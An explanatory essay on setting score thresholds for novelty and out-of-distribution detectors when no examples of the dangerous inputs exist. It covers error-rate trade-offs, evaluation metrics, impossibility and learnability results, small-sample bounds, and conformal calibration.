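# Setting novelty thresholds without examples of the dangerous novelty

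## The score, the threshold and the missing examples

Novelty detection means recognising inputs unlike the ones a system's designers had in mind. A novelty detector usually gives every input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers can test a detector on as much ordinary data as they like and count the false alarms. But they mostly can't test it on the dangerous situations it exists to catch, because they have no examples of them, so they have to pick the threshold without knowing how many of those situations it will miss.

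Lavaland, a small gridworld in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), shows how a system ends up in this position. A hypothetical designer, Alice, programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, and apart from the target, her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. She wants the reward, the number the robot tries to maximise, to be +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot can't observe terrain types directly and has only 50 sensor numbers for each cell, so Alice uses 1,000 examples of the terrain she knows to fit a linear formula that predicts reward from the sensor numbers.

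Then the robot goes out into a map where 5% of the cells are lava, which Alice never thought of. Her formula returns a reward for any 50 numbers, so it returns one for lava too, but nothing in her data constrains that reward, and the robot may well drive straight in. In another version, Alice first trains a classifier and attaches the rewards to its labels. The classifier has to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as target, the terrain with the highest reward.

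Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by having the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The robot considers many reward functions that would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, and plans for the worst case among them. If the robot instead keeps Alice's reward as written but has to notice the lava before acting on that reward, it needs a novelty detector.

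The detector has two parts, a score and a threshold. The score, S(x), is higher for more unusual inputs. In Lavaland it could be the distance from a cell's 50 numbers to the average of the nearest known terrain, scaled by how much that terrain varies. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a distance score of roughly this type on image classifiers, alongside scores based on the classifier's confidence. The detector raises an alarm only when the score exceeds the threshold, τ, that is, when S(x) > τ.

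Most research effort goes into the score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods, gives the same two-part rule and describes the threshold only as "case-dependent".

### One threshold, two hazards

Ordinary data, known in papers as in-distribution (ID) data, comes from the conditions the designers trained the system for. An outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from outside those conditions. A hazard, such as lava, is an outlier on which acting as usual would do harm.

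Any threshold τ produces two error rates, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm, Pr(S > τ | ordinary). The detection rate is the share of hazards (or outliers, depending on the test) that raise an alarm, Pr(S > τ | hazard), and the miss rate is the share that do not. Raising τ lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

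Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alice sets aside a calibration set of ordinary data that she did not train on and finds the score that 95% of it falls below, which is 1.645. She uses that score as her threshold and gets a false alarm rate of 5%.

In two hypothetical worlds, the lava's scores are also normal with standard deviation 1, but their means differ. In the first world the mean is 4, a far hazard that looks nothing like the known terrain. The threshold is 2.355 standard deviations below that mean, so the detector catches 99% of the lava. In the second world the mean is 1, a near hazard. The threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above that mean, so the detector catches 26% of the lava.

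Alice's calibration set looks the same in both worlds. If it holds 10,000 inputs, about 500 of them raise an alarm whichever lava is out there, and a plot of the scores shows the same bell curve. Collecting more ordinary data would not help her either; the limit is a provable one. She can of course move the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate, far hazard | Detection rate, near hazard |
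| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.326 | 1% | 95% | 9% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 99% | 26% |
| 1.282 | 10% | 99.7% | 39% |
| −0.645 | 74% | nearly 100% | 95% |

She can fill in only the first two columns. The strict threshold of 2.326 is a good choice if the lava is far, since it removes four fifths of the false alarms and lowers detection only slightly. If the lava is near, that threshold misses nine hazards in ten, and to detect 95% of them the robot would have to stop on about three out of four ordinary cells, which would make it useless.

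Near hazards are easy to construct. In one variant of Lavaland, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training, but lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Only the combination of readings is new, so a score computed separately for each sensor would not mark the lava as unusual.

### AUROC and FPR95

Research papers rarely report a detection rate at a threshold chosen for use. They report summary metrics instead, most commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies across its full range. The area equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. In the example above, the AUROC is 0.998 for the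 far hazard and 0.76 for the near hazard.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to how a detector performs once a threshold is set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on generated networks of 1,200 nodes, with outliers making up half of the test nodes. When the outliers came from classes absent from training, one detector reached an AUROC of 61.1%, clearly better than guessing. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of the ordinary nodes, it let through 91.6% of the outliers, compared with the 95% that would get through if 5% of nodes were flagged at random.

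*What Information Matters?* (2026), another paper on graphs, warns that AUROC can also look too optimistic when outliers are rare. If one input in a thousand were a far hazard, for which the AUROC is 0.998, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 hazards in 100,000 inputs and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Some papers therefore add AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common outliers are in the test. But whoever designs the test has to choose that proportion. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which treats AUPR as the useful metric for infrequent anomalies, tests with one outlier for every five ordinary inputs, a much higher proportion than most systems will meet.

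FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is measured at a particular threshold. It usually means the share of outliers let through when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. It is 1% for the far hazard and 74% for the near one.

The meaning of the name depends on which class counts as "positive", and papers differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ordinary inputs as positive, which gives the usual meaning. *What Information Matters?* and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* count outliers as positive, so they fix the detection rate at 95% and report the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. *OpenOOD* (2022) counts ordinary inputs as positive, but Zhang and colleagues' update of the benchmark a year later counts outliers as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images,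 calls outliers positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where the detector classifies 95% of ordinary data correctly. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so it is presumably the share of outliers let through.

The conflicting definitions give the same figures in Alice's two worlds because all the bell curves have the same width. If the far hazard's scores had a standard deviation of 2, the figures would differ. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms would miss 12% of the hazards, while one that catches 95% of the hazards would give 24% false alarms. Either the 12% or the 24% could appear in a paper as "FPR95".

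Without examples of lava, Alice can still find the score that 95% of her ordinary inputs stay below, but not the score that 95% of the lava exceeds. An FPR95 measured at 95% detection uses the second score as its threshold, so nobody in her position could set that threshold.

### Why the examples are missing

Sometimes examples are missing just because the hazard is rare. If it turns up once in a million inputs, a log of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none. *2COOOL* (2025), the paper of a workshop on unlabelled hazards in autonomous driving, cites a survey of driving datasets, some of which cover dozens of object categories but still lack the diverse, rare examples needed for a test on out-of-distribution events. Collecting more driving data would eventually help, but slowly, and least with the rarest events.

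In other cases engineers know what the hazard is but can't responsibly collect examples of it for a validation set. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, concede that experiments with novelty in the real world are often infeasible and that researchers have to use virtual substitutes. One of their substitutes adds lava to MiniGrid, a simple gridworld, after the agent has finished training.

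The hazard may also be one that nobody has imagined yet. This was Alice's situation, and it is the hardest, because nobody knows what further data to collect and a simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty this way, as a change that was unanticipated, or even "unanticipatable", during training. They argue that setting a threshold therefore takes "at least implicit foreknowledge" of the anomalies to come, which their rules forbid. That seems slightly too strong. Alice set her threshold at 1.645 with no foreknowledge, though she would need some to tell whether that threshold was any good.

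They admit that this makes their own experiments awkward. To test a detector, a researcher must change the world, so they know the change in advance and have to keep that knowledge from shaping the detector.

### Outliers that are harmless, and dangers that are familiar

Even if Alice found some unusual terrain to test on, a high detection rate on it would not be a detection rate on hazards. A pot of gold lying in the grass would be an outlier too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name this as a limitation of their cautious robot, which avoids good surprises along with bad ones.

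Novel inputs and inputs the model gets wrong overlap only partly, and the mismatch can be measured. Guérin and colleagues took an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and brightened the images step by step. At a brightness factor of 2 it was still right on 80.4%, at 3 on 55.2%, and at 4 on 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the images become outliers, but wherever the line is drawn, a detector that rejects everything beyond it will reject many images the classifier would have got right. The classifier also gets 6.3% of the ordinary images wrong, and a flawless novelty detector would accept all of those. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, and stop using novelty as a proxy. This is sound advice for a team with labelled test data, but it doesn't help Alice, who has no lava cells on which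 to observe an error.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It separates images outside the operating conditions that engineers specified, images within those conditions but unlike the training data, and anomalous behaviour by the model itself. It calls an unusual image a threat, meaning that it could cause a failure, and notes that a robust model will handle some threats without failing.

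*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models can judge danger directly, without relying on novelty. Indukuri and colleagues labelled 610 generated images as safe, anomalous, hazardous or both, then asked vision-language models, which take images and text together, to give the two labels independently. Their "hazardous" is broader than the usage here, as it includes dangers that fit their surroundings. GPT-4.1, with no worked examples in its prompt, caught 95% of the hazardous scenes, but 31% of the scenes it called hazardous were not. Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models rely on oddness as a sign of danger. The labels come from a few non-expert annotators and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a scene was odd or dangerous, and dropped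 those images.

Alice has a few options. She can decide how many false alarms she will tolerate, set the threshold from her ordinary data, and accept that she won't know the detection rate. Or she can train the score or choose the threshold using stand-in outliers, which she might collect, generate, simulate or hold out from her training data. This assumes that the lava will resemble the stand-ins. She can also combine the two, for instance by setting the threshold from ordinary data and using the stand-ins only to check it.

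## What data without hazards can and cannot show

Alice's calibration set looked the same whether the lava was far or near. That example used two hand-picked worlds with bell-shaped scores, but the same result holds for any score, any useful threshold and any amount of ordinary data.

### Why ordinary data leave the detection rate open

A threshold splits the possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Suppose each group contains at least one input that could be a hazard, and call the one that raises an alarm a and the other b. If a hazard takes the form a with probability d and b with probability 1 − d, the detection rate is d, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

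The ordinary distribution is the same in all of these worlds, so any dataset Alice could collect from it is as probable when d is 0 as when d is 1. The data therefore give her no evidence for one value over the other. She can measure the false alarm rate, because it depends only on the ordinary distribution. With 10,000 calibration inputs and about 500 alarms, she knows it to within half a percentage point. Conformal methods, which rank the calibration scores, can turn such a measurement into a formal guarantee.

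The argument applies to any mixture of hazards the detector catches and hazards it misses, not just to the contrived case of a hazard that takes only two forms.

A cleverer statistical method doesn't help either. Suppose Alice has a method that computes a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate, d, from ordinary data. The interval must contain 0 for at least 95% of datasets if d is 0, and 1 for at least 95% of datasets if d is 1. Ordinary data has the same distribution in both cases, so at least 90% of datasets must give an interval that contains both 0 and 1, which means it runs from 0% to 100%.

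A detector that raises an alarm on every input has a detection rate of 100%, and one that never raises an alarm has a rate of 0%, but neither is useful. With any other detector, Alice has to know something about the hazards that rules out b.

### A score that does no better than guessing

The proof deals with one threshold at a time, so it leaves open whether another threshold would do well in the same world. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for almost any score there are outliers for which no threshold beats random guessing.

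A score reduces a whole input to one number, so many different inputs share a score. The construction shifts probability among inputs that share a score while keeping the proportion of inputs at each score the same as in the ordinary data. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores, so the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5. It only requires that a non-negligible part of the ordinary data has scores shared by several different inputs, which is almost always true when an image is given a single score.

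In their example, an ordinary input is a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers, and the score is the log of the pair's probability density (how thickly ordinary data cluster around that point). This score depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. They create outliers by flipping the second number's sign whenever it differs from the first's, so that the signs always agree. Flipping a sign doesn't change the distance, so the score stays the same. The score already uses the true density, so more ordinary data would not improve it.

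The result applies only to detectors that judge one input at a time, and only to outliers that ordinary conditions could also have produced. Every outlier in this example is such a pair, so no detector could be certain about a single one. A bridge that looks the same to a camera before and after its supports crack poses the same problem, but lava that produces entirely new sensor readings doesn't. Twenty ordinary pairs in a row would all have matching signs only about once in a million times. A detector that checked the signs of a whole batch would therefore soon notice the outliers, but a robot that has to decide before its next move can't wait for a batch.

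A model can fit ordinary data well and still fail to detect outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained an image model, PixelCNN++, on pictures of clothing and used the probability it gave each image to look for outliers. It gave handwritten digits higher probabilities than clothing, and the AUROC was 0.097, far worse than guessing. They then retrained the model to give digits low probabilities. The AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood on clothing, the usual measure of fit, fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Two models can therefore fit the ordinary data almost equally well, yet one ranks the outliers as more probable than that data and the other ranks them as less probable. Because they tested the second model on the same kind of outlier they had trained it on, the result doesn't show that it would detect other kinds.

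They explain how with a small calculation. Suppose there are a million equally likely ordinary images and 10,000 possible outliers, and a model wrongly moves 1% of its total probability from the ordinary images to the outliers. Each outlier now has a slightly higher probability than each ordinary image, so the ranking is backwards, but the average log-likelihood on ordinary images falls by only 0.01. With 100 possible outliers, a much smaller error reverses the ranking and lowers the average by only 0.0001.

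### Every score implies a guess about the outliers

Detectors catch some outliers, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows which outliers a given detector suits best. Let p(x) be the density of ordinary inputs and q(x) the density of hazards. Among all detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate raises an alarm wherever the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a cutoff.

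Alice doesn't know q. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, estimated p and treated inputs where it was low as novel, using the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as a test case. This approach has become standard, but it makes an implicit assumption about hazards. If q is the same everywhere, q/p is highest exactly where p is lowest, so an alarm on low density is the best possible detector for hazards spread uniformly over the space of inputs.

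Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make this choice part of the definition of an anomaly. The designer picks a reference distribution and a level ρ, and an input is anomalous if its density relative to the reference is at or below ρ. Many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform reference, so the designer chooses only ρ.

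Steinwart and colleagues also prove that finding the anomalous region is equivalent to training a classifier to separate ordinary data from samples of the reference distribution. The level ρ sets the weight of the reference samples. At ρ = 0.25, for example, the classifier treats ordinary inputs as four times as common as reference samples, so even the threshold depends on a guess about how much outliers matter. The equivalence gives designers a reason to train on generated outliers and lets them measure performance without any hazards. But they can only measure how well the detector catches reference samples, which may be nothing like lava.

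Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, warn that methods based on low density can do arbitrarily badly when hazards are far from uniform and overlap with ordinary data. A stuck sensor is a simple case. Suppose ordinary readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a stuck sensor gives readings close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One detector raises an alarm on the most extreme 5% of ordinary readings, and another on the 5% closest to 0:

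| Alarm on | False alarm rate | Detection rate, outliers uniform from −10 to 10 | Detection rate, stuck sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readings beyond ±1.96 | 5% | 80% | Almost 0% |
| Readings within ±0.063 | 5% | 0.6% | 47% |

The second detector is the best one-reading detector for this fault at a 5% false alarm rate, though it looks absurd because it flags the most typical readings. The ordinary data give no reason to prefer either detector. Most engineers would pick the first, probably with good reason, but that reason comes from knowing how things go wrong.

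### Units change what looks unusual

Even "uniform" has no fixed meaning until the designer chooses a measurement scale. Suppose a robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the natural logarithm of that distance in metres is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the median distance is 1 metre. Alice could estimate the density of either the distances or their logarithms, then set the threshold to flag the 5% of ordinary readings with the lowest density.

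If she uses logarithms, the detector raises an alarm below 0.14 metres and above 7.1 metres. If she uses metres, it raises an alarm below 0.026 metres and above 5.2 metres. Only the logarithmic detector raises an alarm for an obstacle 10 centimetres away, and only the metre detector raises one for an obstacle 6 metres away. Both detectors use the true density and the same data, and they have the same false alarm rate.

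Stretching part of a scale spreads the data there more thinly and lowers the density. If z = f(x) is the new measurement, the density at z is the original density p(x) divided by |f′(x)|, the amount of local stretching. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every input any positive density the designer likes, as long as the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some minimum. One such change makes the density equal everywhere, so a density threshold cannot separate any inputs. With at least two measurements, another can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution.

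In another of their examples, most pixels are shades of black spread over a range of values, and a few are white, packed into a very small range. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a method that looks for low density accepts them because they are packed so tightly. It flags one particular dark shade of grey instead.

They propose scoring each input by the ratio of its density under ordinary data to its density under an explicit guess at the outliers. Changing units scales both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. But if Alice's guess is wrong, she has the same problem as before. The advantage is that she has to write the guess down, so other people can examine and dispute it.

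Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that an input that ordinary conditions never produce has a true density of zero, and a change of coordinates can't alter that. They think this holds for images of clothing and digits, although they concede that nobody can test the assumption. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels gives every image a positive density. Both points are correct under their own assumptions. In practice, models assign some probability to every possible image, so a true density of zero is little help to a designer who sets a threshold on a model's output.

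### Which assumptions restore a guarantee

The impossibility proofs let the hazards be anything, but real hazards are probably more limited. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) use learning theory to study how much Alice would have to rule out for detection to be possible. They consider a set of possible worlds, each with an ordinary distribution and an outlier distribution. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on ordinary data, approaches the lowest error its type of detector can achieve in every world as the data grow. It must do so at a rate that does not depend on the world.

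If every world is allowed, detection is not learnable for any type of detector that can make a real choice. One cause is overlap between ordinary inputs and outliers. Even a single world with overlap makes detection unlearnable if some detectors of the chosen type make no errors on ordinary data and some make none on outliers.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without overlap under three conditions, which many neural networks satisfy. The type of detector has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend the theory to the usual evaluation metrics and again find impossibility results.

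Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the limit on flexibility and allow the amount of data needed to differ from world to world. Even then, a lack of overlap between ordinary inputs and hazards is not enough to make detection learnable. For example, when half of the test inputs are outliers, no method can get its expected error below 25% in every world. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the observed points, and those gaps may contain more ordinary inputs or hazards. Treating the gaps as dangerous raises too many false alarms in some worlds, while treating them as safe misses too many hazards in others.

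The same work disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that learning should succeed when the set of possible detectors is simple enough and includes a perfect one. In the counterexample, the detectors each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. These detectors are very simple, but ordinary data don't show which number to reject.

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions one at a time. In the table, the first row assumes only that outliers never overlap with ordinary inputs, and the other rows add to that:

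| Further assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Learnable with an amount of data fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates outliers from ordinary inputs | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie within a region of known maximum size |
| A known limit on how sharply the density of ordinary inputs, or of outliers, can change | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie within a region of known maximum size |
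| Ordinary inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the ordinary distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The row with the minimum gap is the easiest to put into practice. Suppose Alice knows that no lava reading comes within a distance g of any reading that ordinary terrain can produce. If she raises an alarm whenever an input is farther than g from the nearest ordinary example, she catches all the lava, however little data she has. More data can only reduce the false alarms, because a new ordinary input is then more likely to fall within g of an example she already has.

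Here the threshold comes from knowledge about the hazard, and ordinary data are needed only to measure the false alarm rate. Alice instead chose a 5% false alarm rate and used the threshold that produced it. If that threshold is no greater than g, she has both guarantees. If it is greater, some lava may lie between the two distances, and she can't say how much.

The smoothness assumption works similarly. If the density of hazards is zero at every ordinary input and can't rise quickly, only a small share of hazards can be close to ordinary data. This rules out worlds like the one in the impossibility proof, where all the lava gives a single reading just inside the threshold.

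Fang and colleagues also show that, with fully connected neural networks and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet that condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7398 values, and no dataset will cover a meaningful part of them. Another positive result, for a finite list of possible ordinary distributions, requires that for each one a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error both on ordinary data and on every outlier distribution allowed alongside it. That requirement is roughly what Alice wants to establish, so for her it restates the problem.

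Restrictions restore guarantees, and some of them are reasonable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to meet restrictions like these. Alice can check some of the assumptions against her own data, such as whether ordinary readings stay within a certain range. But she can't check from ordinary data that lava readings are far from ordinary ones, and the size of that gap again depends on her units. Learning from a physicist that molten rock must read at least 500 degrees hotter than any terrain on the map would help her more than another million readings of grass.

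### What an unlabelled log adds

Alice may also have a log from the robot's time in use that contains some unlabelled hazards. Blanchard and colleagues show that such a log can replace the guess about outliers. They train a classifier to distinguish the known ordinary data from the mixed log. If a share π of the log consists of hazards, the likelihood ratio between the log and the ordinary data is (1 − π) + π·q(x)/p(x). This ratio increases with q/p, so the best detector for distinguishing the log from ordinary data is also the best for distinguishing hazards from ordinary data. In the stuck-sensor example, the log would contain a spike of readings near 0, and the classifier would learn to flag them.

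The guarantee requires the ordinary part of the log to follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Otherwise the classifier may learn to detect a harmless difference between the two datasets, such as a change in the weather. The log must also contain enough hazards, because the guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/π, where π is the fraction of inputs in the log that are hazards. If one input in a thousand is a hazard, a small error in separating the two datasets can cause an error a thousand times larger in the detection rate.

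Alice can't work out her detector's detection rate even from a good log. Suppose the detector raises alarms on 5% of calibration inputs and on 5.9% of the log. If hazards make up 1% of the log, it must be catching 95% of them, but if they make up 5%, it is catching only 23%. She can't tell which is true from the alarm rates alone. Blanchard and colleagues need a further condition on the hazards before they can estimate π, the proportion of hazards in the log.

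Checking a log for hazards and finding none puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If 100,000 independent inputs contain no hazards, Alice can be 95% confident that hazards make up less than about 3 in 100,000 of such inputs. The robot can't miss more hazards than it encounters, so the same limit applies to its misses, even if its detection rate is zero. But if the robot takes in a million inputs a day, that limit still allows about 30 missed hazards daily.

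### What a handful of real hazards can show

The figure of 3 in 100,000 comes from the rule of three, which is even more useful once Alice has some real hazards. Suppose she fixes her threshold and tests the detector on n independent hazards, and it misses none. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, which is about 3/n. For 60 hazards, the rule gives a limit of 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%. One miss among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. Alice would need about 300 hazards without a miss to lower it to 1%.

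Just 60 hazards are enough to learn something about the miss rate, which no amount of ordinary data can determine. But they must come from the same distribution as the hazards the robot will meet. If Alice tests only on the far lava from her first world, of which her detector catches 99%, she has a 57% chance of seeing no misses in 60 tests. Her calculation from those tests would be right only for far lava. If half of the lava in use is the near kind, of which the detector catches 26%, the true miss rate is 37%.

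The tests also have to be independent. If the detector tends to catch or miss all the images of a lava pool together, sixty images from six pools may amount to little more than six tests. Six tests without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%.

The rule also counts all misses equally. If only three of the 60 hazards could have destroyed the robot, the test can't rule out a miss rate of up to 63% for hazards of that severity. And the limit applies only to the conditions at the time of the test. If a volcano starts producing a cooler kind of lava, the old result becomes much less relevant, even though the detector hasn't changed.

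### How often the next surprise is a new one

A different calculation, the Good–Turing estimate, deals with hazards that nobody has met yet. If an operator has recorded 1,000 surprises, and 40 of them are of kinds that appear only once, the estimated probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%.

Of the 1,000 surprises on record, 40 are the only one of their kind, so a surprise picked at random has a 4% chance of having no match among the other 999. The next surprise should be in much the same position, which gives it about a 4% chance of being a new kind. This estimate needs no description of the unseen kinds, but it does require that surprises arrive independently from a distribution that stays the same. If the 4% is right, the chance of at least one new kind in the next 100 surprises is 98%.

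The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts the record. Many more kinds will appear only once if every species has its own entry than if they are all grouped as "animal on the road". The estimate also covers only surprises that somebody noticed. If the detector itself produces the record, hazards that never raise an alarm are missing from it, so the 4% leaves out the cases Alice worries about most. An independent record, such as a review of randomly chosen footage, would be better.

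The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are, how dangerous they are, or whether the detector would catch them. The 4% could be a thousand harmless oddities, or it could include one hazard that destroys the robot. The estimate doesn't account for kinds that don't exist yet, either. A record from before electric scooters were common would have given a poor estimate of how often a car would meet something new in the following years.

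Alice can combine the two calculations if her record is independent of the detector and every surprise in it was a real hazard. Suppose she draws 60 hazards at random from the kinds in the record, recreates them faithfully, and the detector misses none. She can then take 5% as the highest plausible miss rate for known kinds, but she has to allow for the detector missing every hazard of a new kind. If 96% of future hazards are of known kinds and 4% are of new ones, the overall miss rate comes to about 9%. This is a rough upper figure because the 4% is an estimate, and almost half of it comes from kinds of hazard she has never seen.

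## Thresholds set from ordinary data alone

Alice can't measure her detection rate, but she can control how often the detector raises false alarms. She chose a rate of 5% and read the threshold off her calibration set. Other designers use cruder or more careful rules, which differ mainly in how much must be true of the data for the false alarm rate to come out as planned.

### Rules of thumb

The most familiar rule, which Alice used, accepts 95% of ordinary data. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for image classifiers, but gives novel inputs lower scores and so flags the lowest 5%. The rule assumes that future ordinary inputs will resemble the calibration set and that the set is large enough for its top 5% of scores to be typical. The 95% figure is a convention, and ordinary data can't show whether 80% or 99% would be better unless the designer treats ordinary inputs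 that the model gets wrong as stand-ins for hazards.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, wanted to protect translation systems and chatbots from unfamiliar text but had no outliers to tune on, so they set their threshold to pass at least 80% of ordinary data. They chose such a low figure because even a carefully prepared training set may contain many outliers. If a fifth of the training set consists of outliers, the threshold roughly separates them from the clean data. If the training set is clean, the detector rejects up to one ordinary sentence in five, which is a lot for a translation service.

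A third rule sets the threshold one standard deviation above the average training score. It comes from an early study of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) scored each situation by how uncertain the agent was about the value of its chosen action, measured in one version by the disagreement among ten estimates. They note that a designer who knows what share of the training data consists of outliers can use that share to place the threshold. Their training data contained no outliers by definition, so they used this rule instead and called it a "viable first solution".

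Under this rule, the false alarm rate depends on the shape of the score distribution. It is 16% if ordinary scores are normal and 21% if they are spread evenly over a range. If the logarithm of the score is normal with standard deviation 1, the rate is 9%. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, only limits the rate to at most 50%. Using three standard deviations lowers the rate for normal scores to 0.13%, but the worst case is still 10%.

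Darrin et al. and Sedlmeier et al. both compute the threshold on training data. This is risky because training adapts a model to those inputs, so new ordinary inputs tend to score higher. In an extreme case, the score is the distance to the nearest training example. Every training input is at distance 0 from itself, so each of the three rules gives a threshold of 0, and the detector flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a training input.

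### The conformal threshold

Holding some ordinary data out of training solves that problem and also guarantees an exact false alarm rate. Suppose Alice has 19 calibration scores and the robot then meets one new ordinary input. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance. If Alice uses the highest calibration score as her threshold, her false alarm rate is therefore 5%, whatever the score measures and however it is distributed.

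Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general form. With n calibration inputs, and with high scores counted as unusual, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the false alarm rate that the designer will tolerate. Let ℓ be α(n + 1) rounded down. Then p(x) is at most α exactly when the new score exceeds the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so that score is the threshold. An ordinary input exceeds it only if its score ranks among the top ℓ of all n + 1 scores, which happens with probability at most ℓ/(n + 1), and therefore at most α. Counting from the lowest calibration score, the threshold has rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*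 (2025) uses this formula to decide when a robot has moved beyond what its learned model of the world can predict.

With 19 inputs and α = 5%, the rank is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. With 18 inputs, the rank is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th score. A new ordinary input exceeds the highest of the 18 scores 1 time in 19, or 5.3% of the time, so even that score is too low a threshold. No finite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in this case, and a detector that follows the formula never raises an alarm. For the same reason, a 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration inputs and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999.

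The extra 1 in the formula matters only for small samples. With 20 calibration inputs, the plain 95% rule uses the 19th score from the bottom and gives an average false alarm rate of 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th and gives 4.8%. With Alice's 10,000 inputs, the two rules choose neighbouring scores. Geng and colleagues leave the 1 out of their p-values, so an input more unusual than the whole sample gets a p-value of 0. With 19 calibration inputs, one ordinary input in 20 would get a p-value of 0, even though that value looks like overwhelming evidence of novelty.

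Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) stress in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure and holds for any detector, good or bad. One of their methods for scarce data is to train the detector ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data and scoring it. Every input is then used for both training and calibration, but the guarantees are weaker than with a single held-out set.

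### The average and the single calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets Alice might have collected. She has only one, and if its scores happen to be low, her threshold will be too low for as long as she uses it.

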